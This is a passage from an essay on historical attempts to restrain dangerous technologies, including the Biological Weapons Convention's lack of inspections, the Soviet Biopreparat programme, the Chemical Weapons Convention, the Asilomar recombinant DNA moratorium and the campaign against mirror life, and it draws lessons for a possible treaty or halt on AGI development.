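The convention's members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. They also promise not to make weapons designed to deliver them, and they had nine months to destroy any stocks. The convention does not list forbidden germs, so it also covers any that scientists create later. But this means that whether a flask of anthrax is legal depends mainly on whether it is meant for vaccines or weapons. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had proposed international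 ownership of uranium mines so that inspectors would not have to judge intentions like this.

The convention does not forbid research, and studying a germ to defend against it can be very hard to distinguish from studying it as a weapon. It also set up no inspections and no organisation to check compliance. A member that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

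Negotiators left inspections out of the convention for several reasons. Britain had already said in the 1960s that verification was not technically possible. Its first draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the final text omitted this. The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspectors on its territory, as it had in the nuclear talks. The Nixon administration had little reason to insist on inspections, because it had already given up biological weapons on the grounds that they weren't worth having. The United States would also still have its nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union cheated.

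### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

In 1973, a year after signing the convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and did make some real medicines. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of five international security agreements and their lessons for AI, reports that Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled enormous quantities of anthrax and smallpox. It prepared some agents for launch on intercontinental missiles. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected to the United States in 1992, estimated that about 30,000 people worked for Biopreparat and 60,000 for the whole programme, so the paper's figure probably includes staff at some military and agricultural laboratories.

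On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. When the United States publicly raised the outbreak in March 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They repeated this explanation for more than a decade, and in 1988 sent doctors to America to present evidence for it. Meselson, who had done much to bring about the American renunciation of biological weapons, thought their account plausible. The convention allowed the United States to ask questions but gave it no right to send anyone to Sverdlovsk.

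Boris Yeltsin, the first president of Russia, acknowledged in May 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson's team could then visit the city. They found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the release. Farm animals had died further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The team estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram of spores. They reconstructed this 13 years later by talking to families and checking weather records, so investigators could probably have done it within months in 1979 if the Soviet Union had let them in.

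Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek defected three years later. In 1992 Yeltsin banned offensive work, and Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit suspicious sites. They saw civilian laboratories but never the main military ones, and the visits stopped within a few years. The US State Department has judged in its recent compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive programme.

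Without inspections, a country that complied also had no way to prove it. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In December 1991 he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation, found no sign of a weapons programme, and realised they had been wrong. By then Biopreparat had spent 18 years competing with an American programme that did not exist.

### The protocol that failed

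In 1991 the members of the convention asked a group of experts, known as VEREX, to examine ways of checking compliance from a scientific point of view. Two years later the experts reported on 21 measures, such as declarations, inspections and sampling, and concluded that none would be enough alone but that some might work in combination. Diplomats then spent more than six years turning these ideas into a draft protocol. Under the 2001 draft, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, an international body would have visited some of these at random, and members could have demanded an investigation of any site they suspected.

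The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that the measures would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". American officials also worried that inspectors would learn the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. These objections could both be true, because an inspector might see nothing wrong at a weapons site that had cleaned up beforehand and still learn a good deal about an honest company's production methods. Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement will have to balance openness against secrecy, and they expect countries to accept more intrusive checks only if they perceive greater danger.

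Two months after the rejection, *The New York Times* reported on a secret American project called Bacchus. To test whether anyone could build a small germ factory without attracting attention, defence officials had built one in the Nevada desert with equipment bought on the open market, and had used it to make harmless relatives of anthrax. The project supports Mahley's argument about undeclared sites, and it also suggests that the United States had activities it would not have wanted to show inspectors.

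For the next two decades members relied mostly on annual reports about their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks, which nobody checks. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) gives a recent example. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of breaking the convention through a network of more than 300 laboratories. He offered no documents, and the convention has no procedure that could settle the question. Russia had taken a similar complaint about laboratories in Ukraine to the UN Security Council in 2022, where only China voted with it. Without inspectors, governments can easily make false accusations or deny true ones.

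### The talks of 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the members agreed to put verification back on the agenda and set up a working group, which must report to a conference in 2027. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In December 2025 Russian objections limited the annual meeting of members to procedural matters, as Richard Guthrie, who follows the talks for a non-governmental project, reports in CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). In August 2026 the convention's support office calculated that delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the group's report, either formally or in side meetings, but all of it remains provisional until they accept the whole report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) lists the remaining disputes, which delegates had only five more days to negotiate, from 7 to 11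 December. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States had questioned wording about whether verification would be legally binding.

Even if delegates adopt the draft, inspections would not follow soon. The draft would create another working group to discuss verification, and in August delegates were still negotiating over what that group could discuss. Delegates also disagree about trade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a split between states that want easier access to biological materials and equipment and states that want to keep the right to refuse exports. Bans on dual-use technologies tend to cause this dispute because controls on weapons also restrict civilian uses such as medicine. An AI treaty that restricted chips would face the same dispute immediately.

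On 23 September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had opposed new verification measures for more than two decades. The Russian government welcomed the idea, according to Responsible Statecraft. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged diplomats to spend less time analysing the details and more on using the political opening. By contrast, *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), on the disarmament blog The Trench, finds little substance in the two minutes Trump gave to the subject. In December 2025 the United States held an event on the proposal in Geneva and sent a senior State Department official, but left many questions open.

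AI might help by comparing shipping records, scientific papers and outbreak reports across 189 countries to find patterns that a human analyst would miss. But it could not make a government hand over records or open a locked building, and those were the obstacles at Sverdlovsk. The related idea of an international agreement to control the use of AI to create biological weapons has met more scepticism. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) calls it disconnected from reality.

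### The chemical treaty and its inspectors

Negotiators set chemical weapons aside in 1971 but promised to return to them, and the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and it created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check compliance.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
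|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| Staff | A support office, with three people when it opened in 2006 | About 500 |
| What members report | Laboratories, outbreaks and vaccine plants, in annual reports that nobody checks | Weapons, and factories that make or use certain chemicals |
| Inspections | None | Routine visits to reported sites, and short-notice visits to any site that another member suspects |
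| Destroying old weapons | Each country did it alone | Inspectors watch |

The OPCW can send a "challenge" inspection within 12 hours of giving notice, and the country concerned has no right to refuse. The organisation's executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No government has ever requested one. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

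Routine verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention has gone much better. By July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last chemical weapons, inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Russia had the largest share. Russia and the United States missed the treaty's deadline by years, but the convention got rid of weapons that its members had spent decades accumulating, and other governments did not have to take this on trust.

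Syria shows the limits of inspections. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and within weeks Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under American and Russian pressure. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which the OPCW removed and destroyed, but it had not declared everything. Its forces attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin in April 2017. They also repeatedly dropped chlorine, which inspectors could not have confiscated because it is an ordinary industrial chemical used to treat water. Investigators established what had happened, but Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to protect Syria. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021.

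Syria began to cooperate only after its government fell in December 2024. Members have since restored its rights, and inspectors oversaw the destruction of 42 more munitions in August 2026, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. In the same statement, Britain accused Russia of repeatedly using Novichok nerve agents, including in the 2018 attack in England that led to Dawn Sturgess's death. Less than six months before that attack, inspectors had confirmed that Russia had destroyed all its declared weapons.

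### What a pessimist about AGI can take from this

Pessimists argue from biological weapons that a ban on dual-use work in small, ordinary-looking buildings cannot be checked and so depends on trust. Such a ban rewards cheating, because honest countries disarm while the dishonest one gets a monopoly. AI research, at least on better algorithms, needs even less equipment than biology, so they conclude that a treaty against AGI would leave it to the least scrupulous government. In 2000, the Extropy Institute similarly warned Bill Joy that only responsible people would obey a partial ban.

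Wasil and colleagues contrast the Biological Weapons Convention with the nuclear and chemical agreements, which allow inspections, and argue that any AI agreement will need strong verification from the start. Their argument implies that the convention failed because of a design mistake that an AI treaty could avoid, whereas pessimists think the design followed from the nature of the technology.

The evidence on what inspectors would have found is mixed. In a country with 2,000 sites that could grow large amounts of bacteria, inspectors who visited 50 at random each year would have a 2.5 per cent chance of visiting a particular guilty site in any year, and about a 22 per cent chance over ten years. Even at a guilty site, they might see nothing suspicious. They would probably miss a factory as small as the one built in Project Bacchus.

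The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat had dozens of sites and tens of thousands of employees. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four of its institutes under a private arrangement with Moscow. Their hosts had weeks to prepare and evaded many questions, but the visitors still saw equipment that peaceful work could not explain, including a chamber for testing explosions, and left convinced they had seen part of a weapons programme. An inspectorate in the 1970s might not have proved a violation, but it would have made a programme on that scale much harder to run, and the Soviet Union could not have blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths on contaminated meat for 13 years.

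The best test of determined inspectors comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had the power to go almost anywhere in the country. Iraq had disguised its main germ weapons factory, Al Hakam, as an animal feed plant, and inspectors visited it repeatedly but could not prove what it was for. They made progress by checking purchases, which showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, while its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq admitted making biological agents in July 1995, and admitted putting them into bombs and missiles only after a senior official defected the following month. Uncovering the programme took the inspectors four years, even in a defeated country that could not refuse them entry, and no great power has ever accepted inspections like that.

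The cases suggest that inspections can stop large programmes but will miss small ones. That was acceptable for germ weapons, because a small stock is far less useful in a war than a large one. It would be acceptable for AGI only if building AGI takes a large programme. Whether it does depends on chips and algorithms, so it can't be inferred from the biological weapons cases.

### Did the treaty do any good?

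Guthrie, in CBW Events, gives the convention a major part of the credit for biological weapons not spreading as widely as many commentators had feared. There is little direct evidence for this. Britain gave up its programme in the 1950s and the United States in 1969, before there was a treaty. After 1972 the Soviet programme grew, and Iraq and South Africa started new ones. In the late 1980s American officials spoke of about ten countries working on such weapons. In its recent reports, the State Department accuses only Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes, and expresses concern about a few other countries. These counts are based as much on suspicion as on fact, and the decline had other causes too. A war ended Iraq's programme, and South Africa's closed as white minority rule came to an end.

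The convention probably had more effect on governments that never started a biological weapons program. In a member country, a general who wanted germ weapons would have had to ask his government to break the law in secret, for a weapon it could never admit to having. The convention also gave Yeltsin a standard to return to. No government today defends biological weapons in public, and even Medvedev, in his accusation, assumed that breaking the convention is shameful. This kind of pressure works on countries with little interest in the weapon, but it did not stop the Soviet program.

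So low military usefulness seems to have mattered more than the law, at least for the United States. Nixon's generals valued chemical weapons, and governments took another 23 years to agree to ban them, with a large inspectorate to enforce the ban. Governments gave up germ weapons without inspections because many of them were not very worried about others cheating. Wasil and colleagues are therefore right that AI would need strong verification, since few governments would expect AGI to be useless. But the contrast between the two treaties is weaker evidence that inspections *cause* compliance, because governments valued the two kinds of weapons differently.

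The Soviet case complicates this explanation. Soviet leaders also had plenty of nuclear weapons, yet they still thought biological weapons worth the labour of tens of thousands of people. How useful the weapons seemed depended partly on which government was judging them. However, the Soviet Union gained very little from cheating. It never used its strategic biological weapons, and American nuclear weapons deterred it as much as before. Cheating gave it a monopoly, as the pessimist says, but that monopoly did not change the balance of power. If Shulman and Armstrong are right that a short lead in AI might be decisive, the same kind of cheating would be far more serious.

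Optimists can reply that a country that secretly built misaligned superintelligence would be among its victims, so it would gain nothing by cheating. The Soviet response to the Sverdlovsk accident gives some reason to doubt that this would deter a government. The weapons programme killed Soviet citizens in a Soviet city, yet the leaders who knew the cause kept the programme going. They moved anthrax production to a thinly populated part of Kazakhstan, where a new plant at Stepnogorsk could make 300 tonnes in a wartime season, according to Alibek. They may have thought 66 deaths were tolerable, which nobody could say of human extinction. But they also thought they knew how to prevent the next accident, and an AI developer who had survived a first one might well think the same.

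## What did the Asilomar moratorium on recombinant DNA achieve?

While the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its germ weapons programme, biologists in the West were deciding whether to hold back some of their own experiments, though no treaty or law required them to. The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genes from different organisms. A bacterium given this DNA copies it every time it divides and may start to make the protein the foreign gene codes for.

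### The letter of July 1974

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer in other animals, to DNA from bacteria. He planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, the bacterium that most laboratories used and that also lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor in New York. One of the teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to say how dangerous he thought it was. Berg was annoyed, but after talking to colleagues he could not be certain that his staff would be safe, so he postponed the experiment.

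In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference about a method he had developed with Stanley Cohen of Stanford. It let an ordinary laboratory join DNA from almost any two organisms, whereas Berg's technique had taken unusual skill. The scientists at the conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, he was shocked to learn that some researchers were already planning the kind of tumour virus experiment he had given up.

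In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues on his committee asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, which might spread cancer genes from one gut to another. The committee asked scientists to think carefully before copying other animal DNA in bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American research in the field, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The committee admitted that it had almost no data and was acting on potential dangers.

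Nobody could enforce the moratorium, but by all accounts everyone observed it. Much of the evidence comes from the organisers, and Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, sensibly adds that everyone complied as far as anyone can know. Scientists who broke the moratorium could not have published their results without admitting it, which gave them a strong reason to comply, but also a reason to keep quiet if they hadn't.

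### Grading the experiments

About 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists met at Asilomar in the last week of February 1975. A sizeable minority thought that nobody should ever restrict science. The organisers did not expect agreement and wanted to avoid a vote. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained what might happen to scientists and their universities if a recombinant organism hurt someone. His talk frightened many participants. The next day they insisted on voting and approved the recommendations by a large majority. Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter, voted against them.

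The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out a scheme that matched precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, rather than allowing or forbidding the whole field.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Access for laboratory staff only, no sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
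| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in the room, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, bacteria that testing has shown cannot spread |
| Too dangerous for now | Defer: DNA from the most dangerous germs, toxin genes, and large cultures that could make harmful products |

The conference ended the moratorium after seven months. In July 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on its recommendations, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Most academic biologists had to follow the guidelines because the NIH made them a condition of its grants, but companies did not have to.

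Researchers made huge numbers of recombinant organisms without serious harm, and the NIH loosened its rules in December 1978. Berg and Maxine Singer, another of the organisers, wrote in 1995 that most recombinant DNA experiments were no longer regulated and that good high schools taught them.

An AI halt would need a way to decide when its purpose had been met, and the treaties surveyed earlier offer little help with that. The NIH guidelines are a better model because their designers expected to loosen them as evidence came in. But that evidence came from doing the experiments behind barriers and seeing no harm, which would not be a safe way to find out whether superintelligence is dangerous.

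### What Grace found

MIRI listed recombinant DNA as a case to investigate in 2013, and Grace (2015) reported on it in *The Asilomar Conference*. She wanted to know whether people had ever succeeded at something that resembled preparing for AI. Her evidence included scientists' recollections, a 1982 history by Sheldon Krimsky, and interviews with Berg, his co-organiser David Baltimore and the Harvard geneticist George Church. She also interviewed Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell about early responses to future risks. MIRI noted that nobody had separately vetted her conclusions. Two of her interviewees had organised the conference and may have remembered it favourably, but she also reports its critics at length.

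Recombinant DNA resembled AI in several ways. The danger was fairly new and hard to estimate, and scientists could not safely learn by making mistakes. But many leading people in the field were worried about it, and three of the five Asilomar organisers won Nobel Prizes, whereas Grace thought AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk. That has changed since 2015, when few prominent AI researchers spoke publicly about the risk.

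The biggest difference was timing. MIRI was worried about a danger that might be decades away, whereas Berg was planning to do his experiment next. Baltimore told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years off, because they had enough to do dealing with what was already possible. So Asilomar is weak evidence that scientists will act on a distant risk.

The feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, and experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this in 1975. Grace rightly does not treat the outcome as proof that they were foolish, since a person can think an accident is unlikely and still want precautions if it could cause an epidemic. But because the dangers were so small, the precautions never faced a real threat, and some of the specially weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed.

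Her most useful argument is that the value of such precautions depends on how much harm a single accident would do. Suppose dangerous organisms escape from laboratories about once a month, and strict procedures halve the rate. If the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the harm, but if the first escape destroys civilisation, they only delay the disaster by about a month. If the pessimists about alignment are right, halving the rate of accidents with superintelligence would help just as little.

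Grace found two benefits that did not depend on whether the danger was real. The conference improved general laboratory safety, which had slipped as biochemists with no training in handling microbes rushed into the field. It also plausibly averted regulation and helped the scientists win public trust. Grace leaves open whether scientists or governments should make the rules, and therefore whether this second benefit was good for everyone else.

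The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* goes further than Grace, stating that none of the controls proposed by federal, state and local legislators became law. That is true of Congress but not of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. Its city council temporarily halted the riskier experiments in 1976, appointed a review board of mostly non-scientists, and then passed its own rules. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

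### A precedent for both sides

According to an optimistic article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns on human biotechnology, a self-imposed moratorium on basic research was unprecedented, "but it worked". Scientists in several countries, some of them rivals, stopped promising experiments before anyone had been hurt, and they did so without inspectors or penalties. They stopped at least for a while, which is evidence against the claim that researchers will never give up an exciting experiment.

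Pessimists reply that the scientists gave up very little. The halt lasted seven months and covered two types of experiment, while most of the field carried on. Berg's committee kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it. The field was also small enough for its leaders to know one another. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today because competition and commercial pressure are more intense.

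Commercial interest in recombinant DNA was only beginning at the time of the moratorium. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first major company to use the new methods, in April 1976, more than a year after the moratorium ended. In 1977, a laboratory at his university that was racing to copy the insulin gene used a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, that the NIH had not yet certified. The breach was modest, but it came as soon as there was a valuable product to compete for. Commercial interest does not always weaken safety rules, though. Grace found that companies generally followed the guidelines more rigorously than universities did, because they had more money for safety and feared lawsuits. Still, Berg thought the prospect of profitable products ended Congress's interest in banning the research.

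Critics also suspect that scientists acted mainly to keep the government out. Many participants openly wanted to avoid outside regulation, and the organisers declined to publish one working group's dissent at length beside the main recommendations. Sundaram notes that only one bioethicist took part and that the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. The scientists could also be poor judges of their own work. Several noticed that people considered their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous, and Pollack has said that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own research had been at stake.

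The biologists' wish to avoid regulation does not make the moratorium a sham. That motive is useful if it produces good rules, and in this case it produced rules stricter than the danger required. The episode also suggests that self-restraint works better when regulation is a credible threat. AI companies that expect no regulation have less reason to restrain themselves than the biologists had.

The omission of biological warfare was more serious. Berg and Baltimore defended it, arguing that the scientists had no control over weapons programmes and that agreement was easier on purely technical questions. But by then the Soviet Union had already set up Biopreparat. Former members of the Soviet programme say it went on to make plague and anthrax bacteria that resisted antibiotics, which is close to the first type of experiment Berg's committee had asked the world to defer. The moratorium could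 restrain people who published their work and wanted their colleagues' respect, but not a government building weapons in secret. Preventing a state from building AGI in secret would also require something stronger.

### Szilárd's campaign for secrecy

Nuclear physicists had tried to restrain themselves 35 years earlier. In 1934, the Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might produce an explosion, and patented the idea. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) reports that the British War Office refused to keep his patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936. In December 1938, German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Szilárd, by then in New York, feared a German bomb and began urging other physicists not to publish related results.

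Several American physicists agreed to keep quiet, some of them reluctantly, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused because it had no assurance that everyone else would do the same and did not want to lose credit for its discoveries. In April 1939 the French group published its estimate that each splitting atom released more than three neutrons, enough in principle to keep a chain reaction going. After this one refusal, the Americans abandoned the arrangement and published their own results. Within days, two German physicists had written to their army about the possibility of nuclear explosives.

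Szilárd tried again in 1940, when the war had made secrecy easier to accept. He and his allies persuaded many leading scientists and journal editors, and a committee of American physicists began to review papers on fission before publication. The committee acted too late to stop a paper that June on the first element heavier than uranium, which gave other physicists a clue about how to make plutonium. But Szilárd had already persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold their finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German measurements on less pure graphite suggested that graphite would not work, and the German programme relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce.

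Secrecy may therefore have slowed the German programme. Historians disagree about how much, because some German physicists understood the problem with impurities and the programme was short of money and materials anyway. Secrecy also had an unexpected drawback. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet bomb programme.

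Szilárd's campaign is a weak precedent for a halt on AGI because he was restraining publication, not research. In 1939 he also helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt, warning of German atomic bombs and encouraging American work on fission. He wanted to slow Germany down so that its opponents would not lose. AI companies could similarly keep their best training methods secret, which might delay a rival without making anyone stop. Berg's method required openness. The biologists announced exactly which experiments they were deferring so that others could join them.

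### Later Asilomars, including one for AI

In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, the law professor Hank Greely looked for other cases in which scientists called for a moratorium and then met to settle the issues. He found too few to judge the method. A 2010 meeting on geoengineering at Asilomar produced principles, but apparently no call for a halt. The US government suspended funding for some risky virus research in October 2014, but researchers had not made that decision themselves. Scientists called for a pause on editing inheritable human genes in 2015, but that call was still recent.

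In January 2012, after two laboratories had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work, which they later extended to a year. Like the moratorium of 1974, the pause covered a narrow set of experiments in a small field and ended when the researchers decided that the precautions were good enough.

AI researchers adopted the name in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar. The 23 Asilomar AI Principles had more than 1,500 signatures by the end of the month, according to CSER (2017), the Cambridge research centre that helped draft them. The principles called for cooperation between developers to avoid cutting corners on safety, strict control of self-improving systems, and superintelligence that serves all of humanity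 rather than one state or organisation.

The 1975 conference listed experiments, the precautions for each, and some that nobody should do yet, so a laboratory could tell whether it was complying. The AI principles did not say what a developer had to stop doing, or at what point, and no funder made them a condition of funding. Several companies whose leaders or researchers signed them went on to compete fiercely. When the Future of Life Institute asked in March 2023 for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, no major developer agreed to it, although some companies have since paused particular work of their own.

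Sundaram notes that people have invoked an "Asilomar moment" for nanotechnology and geoengineering as well as AI, and thinks that treating Asilomar as the ideal shows how little we understand about good self-governance. She would rather look at everything that shapes a field, including how it trains its scientists and what employees are prepared to object to. Her criticism seems fair for AI. The 2017 meeting borrowed the venue and the idea of agreed principles from 1975, but it lacked the specific request and the funder willing to back it that had made the original effective.

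### The campaign against mirror life

Biologists have since tried to stop the creation of mirror bacteria, which would be much more dangerous than anything that frightened Berg. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. The immune system and the viruses that prey on bacteria work largely by recognising shapes, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium. It could then infect people, animals and plants, with little to keep its numbers down.

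Nobody has built a mirror organism. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* against trying, and published a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal, but their analysis changed their minds. They thought the technology was at least a decade away. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, they want a moratorium until there is compelling evidence of safety. They expect that little would be lost, because research on individual mirror molecules, some of them promising as drugs, could continue.

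Their campaign has moved quickly. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have confirmed they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’* names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation as one of them and quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass calling for laws to ensure that nobody can build mirror life.

In July 2026 the White House approved a policy that bars federal money for the riskiest biological research (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The policy covers the creation of mirror organisms but is not a general ban on privately funded work, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance. Officials scheduled it to take effect in mid-November 2026 (Infection Control Today, 2026). The NIH's 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA also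 relied on federal funding and did not generally restrict privately funded work.

Scientists have not settled where to draw the line on mirror-life research. Participants in a discussion reported by the US National Academies suggested that a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine cells use to make proteins, might be a red line because it could open a path to a self-copying organism. They also wanted research to narrow experts' disagreement about the risk, and thought it too early to choose particular safeguards. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that an international conference in Singapore discussed the subject on 28 September 2026, and that British scientific advisers think a mirror bacterium's unusual chemistry might also make it worse at infecting people.

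In the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that governments cannot wait for an early accident and then respond, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to work with China on shared risk assessments and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. That promise would be reckless in an ordinary arms race, but it makes sense here if a second mirror organism would add to the danger without protecting anyone from the first. Advocates of restraint make the same argument about misaligned superintelligence.

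Mirror life is therefore a closer precedent for a halt on AGI than recombinant DNA is. Scientists are trying to stop a danger before it exists, and some are giving up their own ambitions to do it. But mirror bacteria are much easier to give up than AGI. Drug companies can have the useful mirror molecules without the bacteria, and few investors are waiting for the bacteria themselves, whereas AI developers would have to give up better versions of the product they sell. The mirror-life campaign's hardest test will come if a laboratory gets close to building a mirror cell and finds a reason to want one.

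## Which technologies have been successfully restrained, and why?

Several writers on AI have compiled lists of restrained technologies to answer the claim that people always build what they can. One list includes the recombinant DNA moratorium. Governments and scientists made real sacrifices to give up some of these technologies, while others never worked well enough for anyone to miss them.

### The lists

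Grace's list of technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value includes nuclear energy, human cloning, the strep A vaccine trials, fracking, genetically modified food, recreational drugs, gene drives (genetic changes that spread themselves through a wild population) and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). She also includes nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, but wonders whether these aren't useful.

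Grace thinks economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people assume, even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. At the time, bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which people could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed only three cases that the project had investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Its list of plausible cases not yet examined included ozone-depleting chemicals and the genetic engineering of humans.

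The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gave a longer list in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the law site Verfassungsblog. Many of his examples are military, including nuclear-powered aircraft, most of the 30 or so national nuclear weapons programmes, and the physicist Edward Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb, which would have had 670,000 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Others are civilian, such as a Soviet forerunner of the internet that a government committee cancelled. Maas says his working list has about 160 candidates, many of which need much more analysis.

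Some entries in Maas's list look weak. He attributes the decline of electric cars after 1900 to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. The batteries' weight and limited range probably mattered more. He also lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but CNAS found that Japan never formally outlawed them. After the Tokugawa family unified the country in 1603, its government moved the gunsmiths to one city, put them on salaries and ordered very few guns. This lasted while Japan was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, its 64-pounder guns faced coastal cannon more than 200 years old that fired shot of six to eight pounds. A new government rearmed the country within a few decades.

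Shorter lists can be even less reliable. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) names human cloning, inheritable human gene engineering, eugenics and advanced biological weapons as technologies that humanity declined to develop or stopped advancing. But governments sterilised hundreds of thousands of people in the name of eugenics before giving it up, and the Soviet Union built advanced biological weapons. Maastricht University (2019) quotes the researcher Koretsky, who counts coal among the technologies that people have successfully abandoned, although the world has burned record amounts of it in recent years.

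### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. By the 1980s engineers could also build portable lasers that damaged the eyes of people a kilometre or more away. Sweden and Switzerland called for a ban in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together military and medical experts to study the idea. By 1995 a Chinese state company was offering such a weapon for sale, and the US Army was preparing to buy its own, officially for use against enemy sights and cameras.

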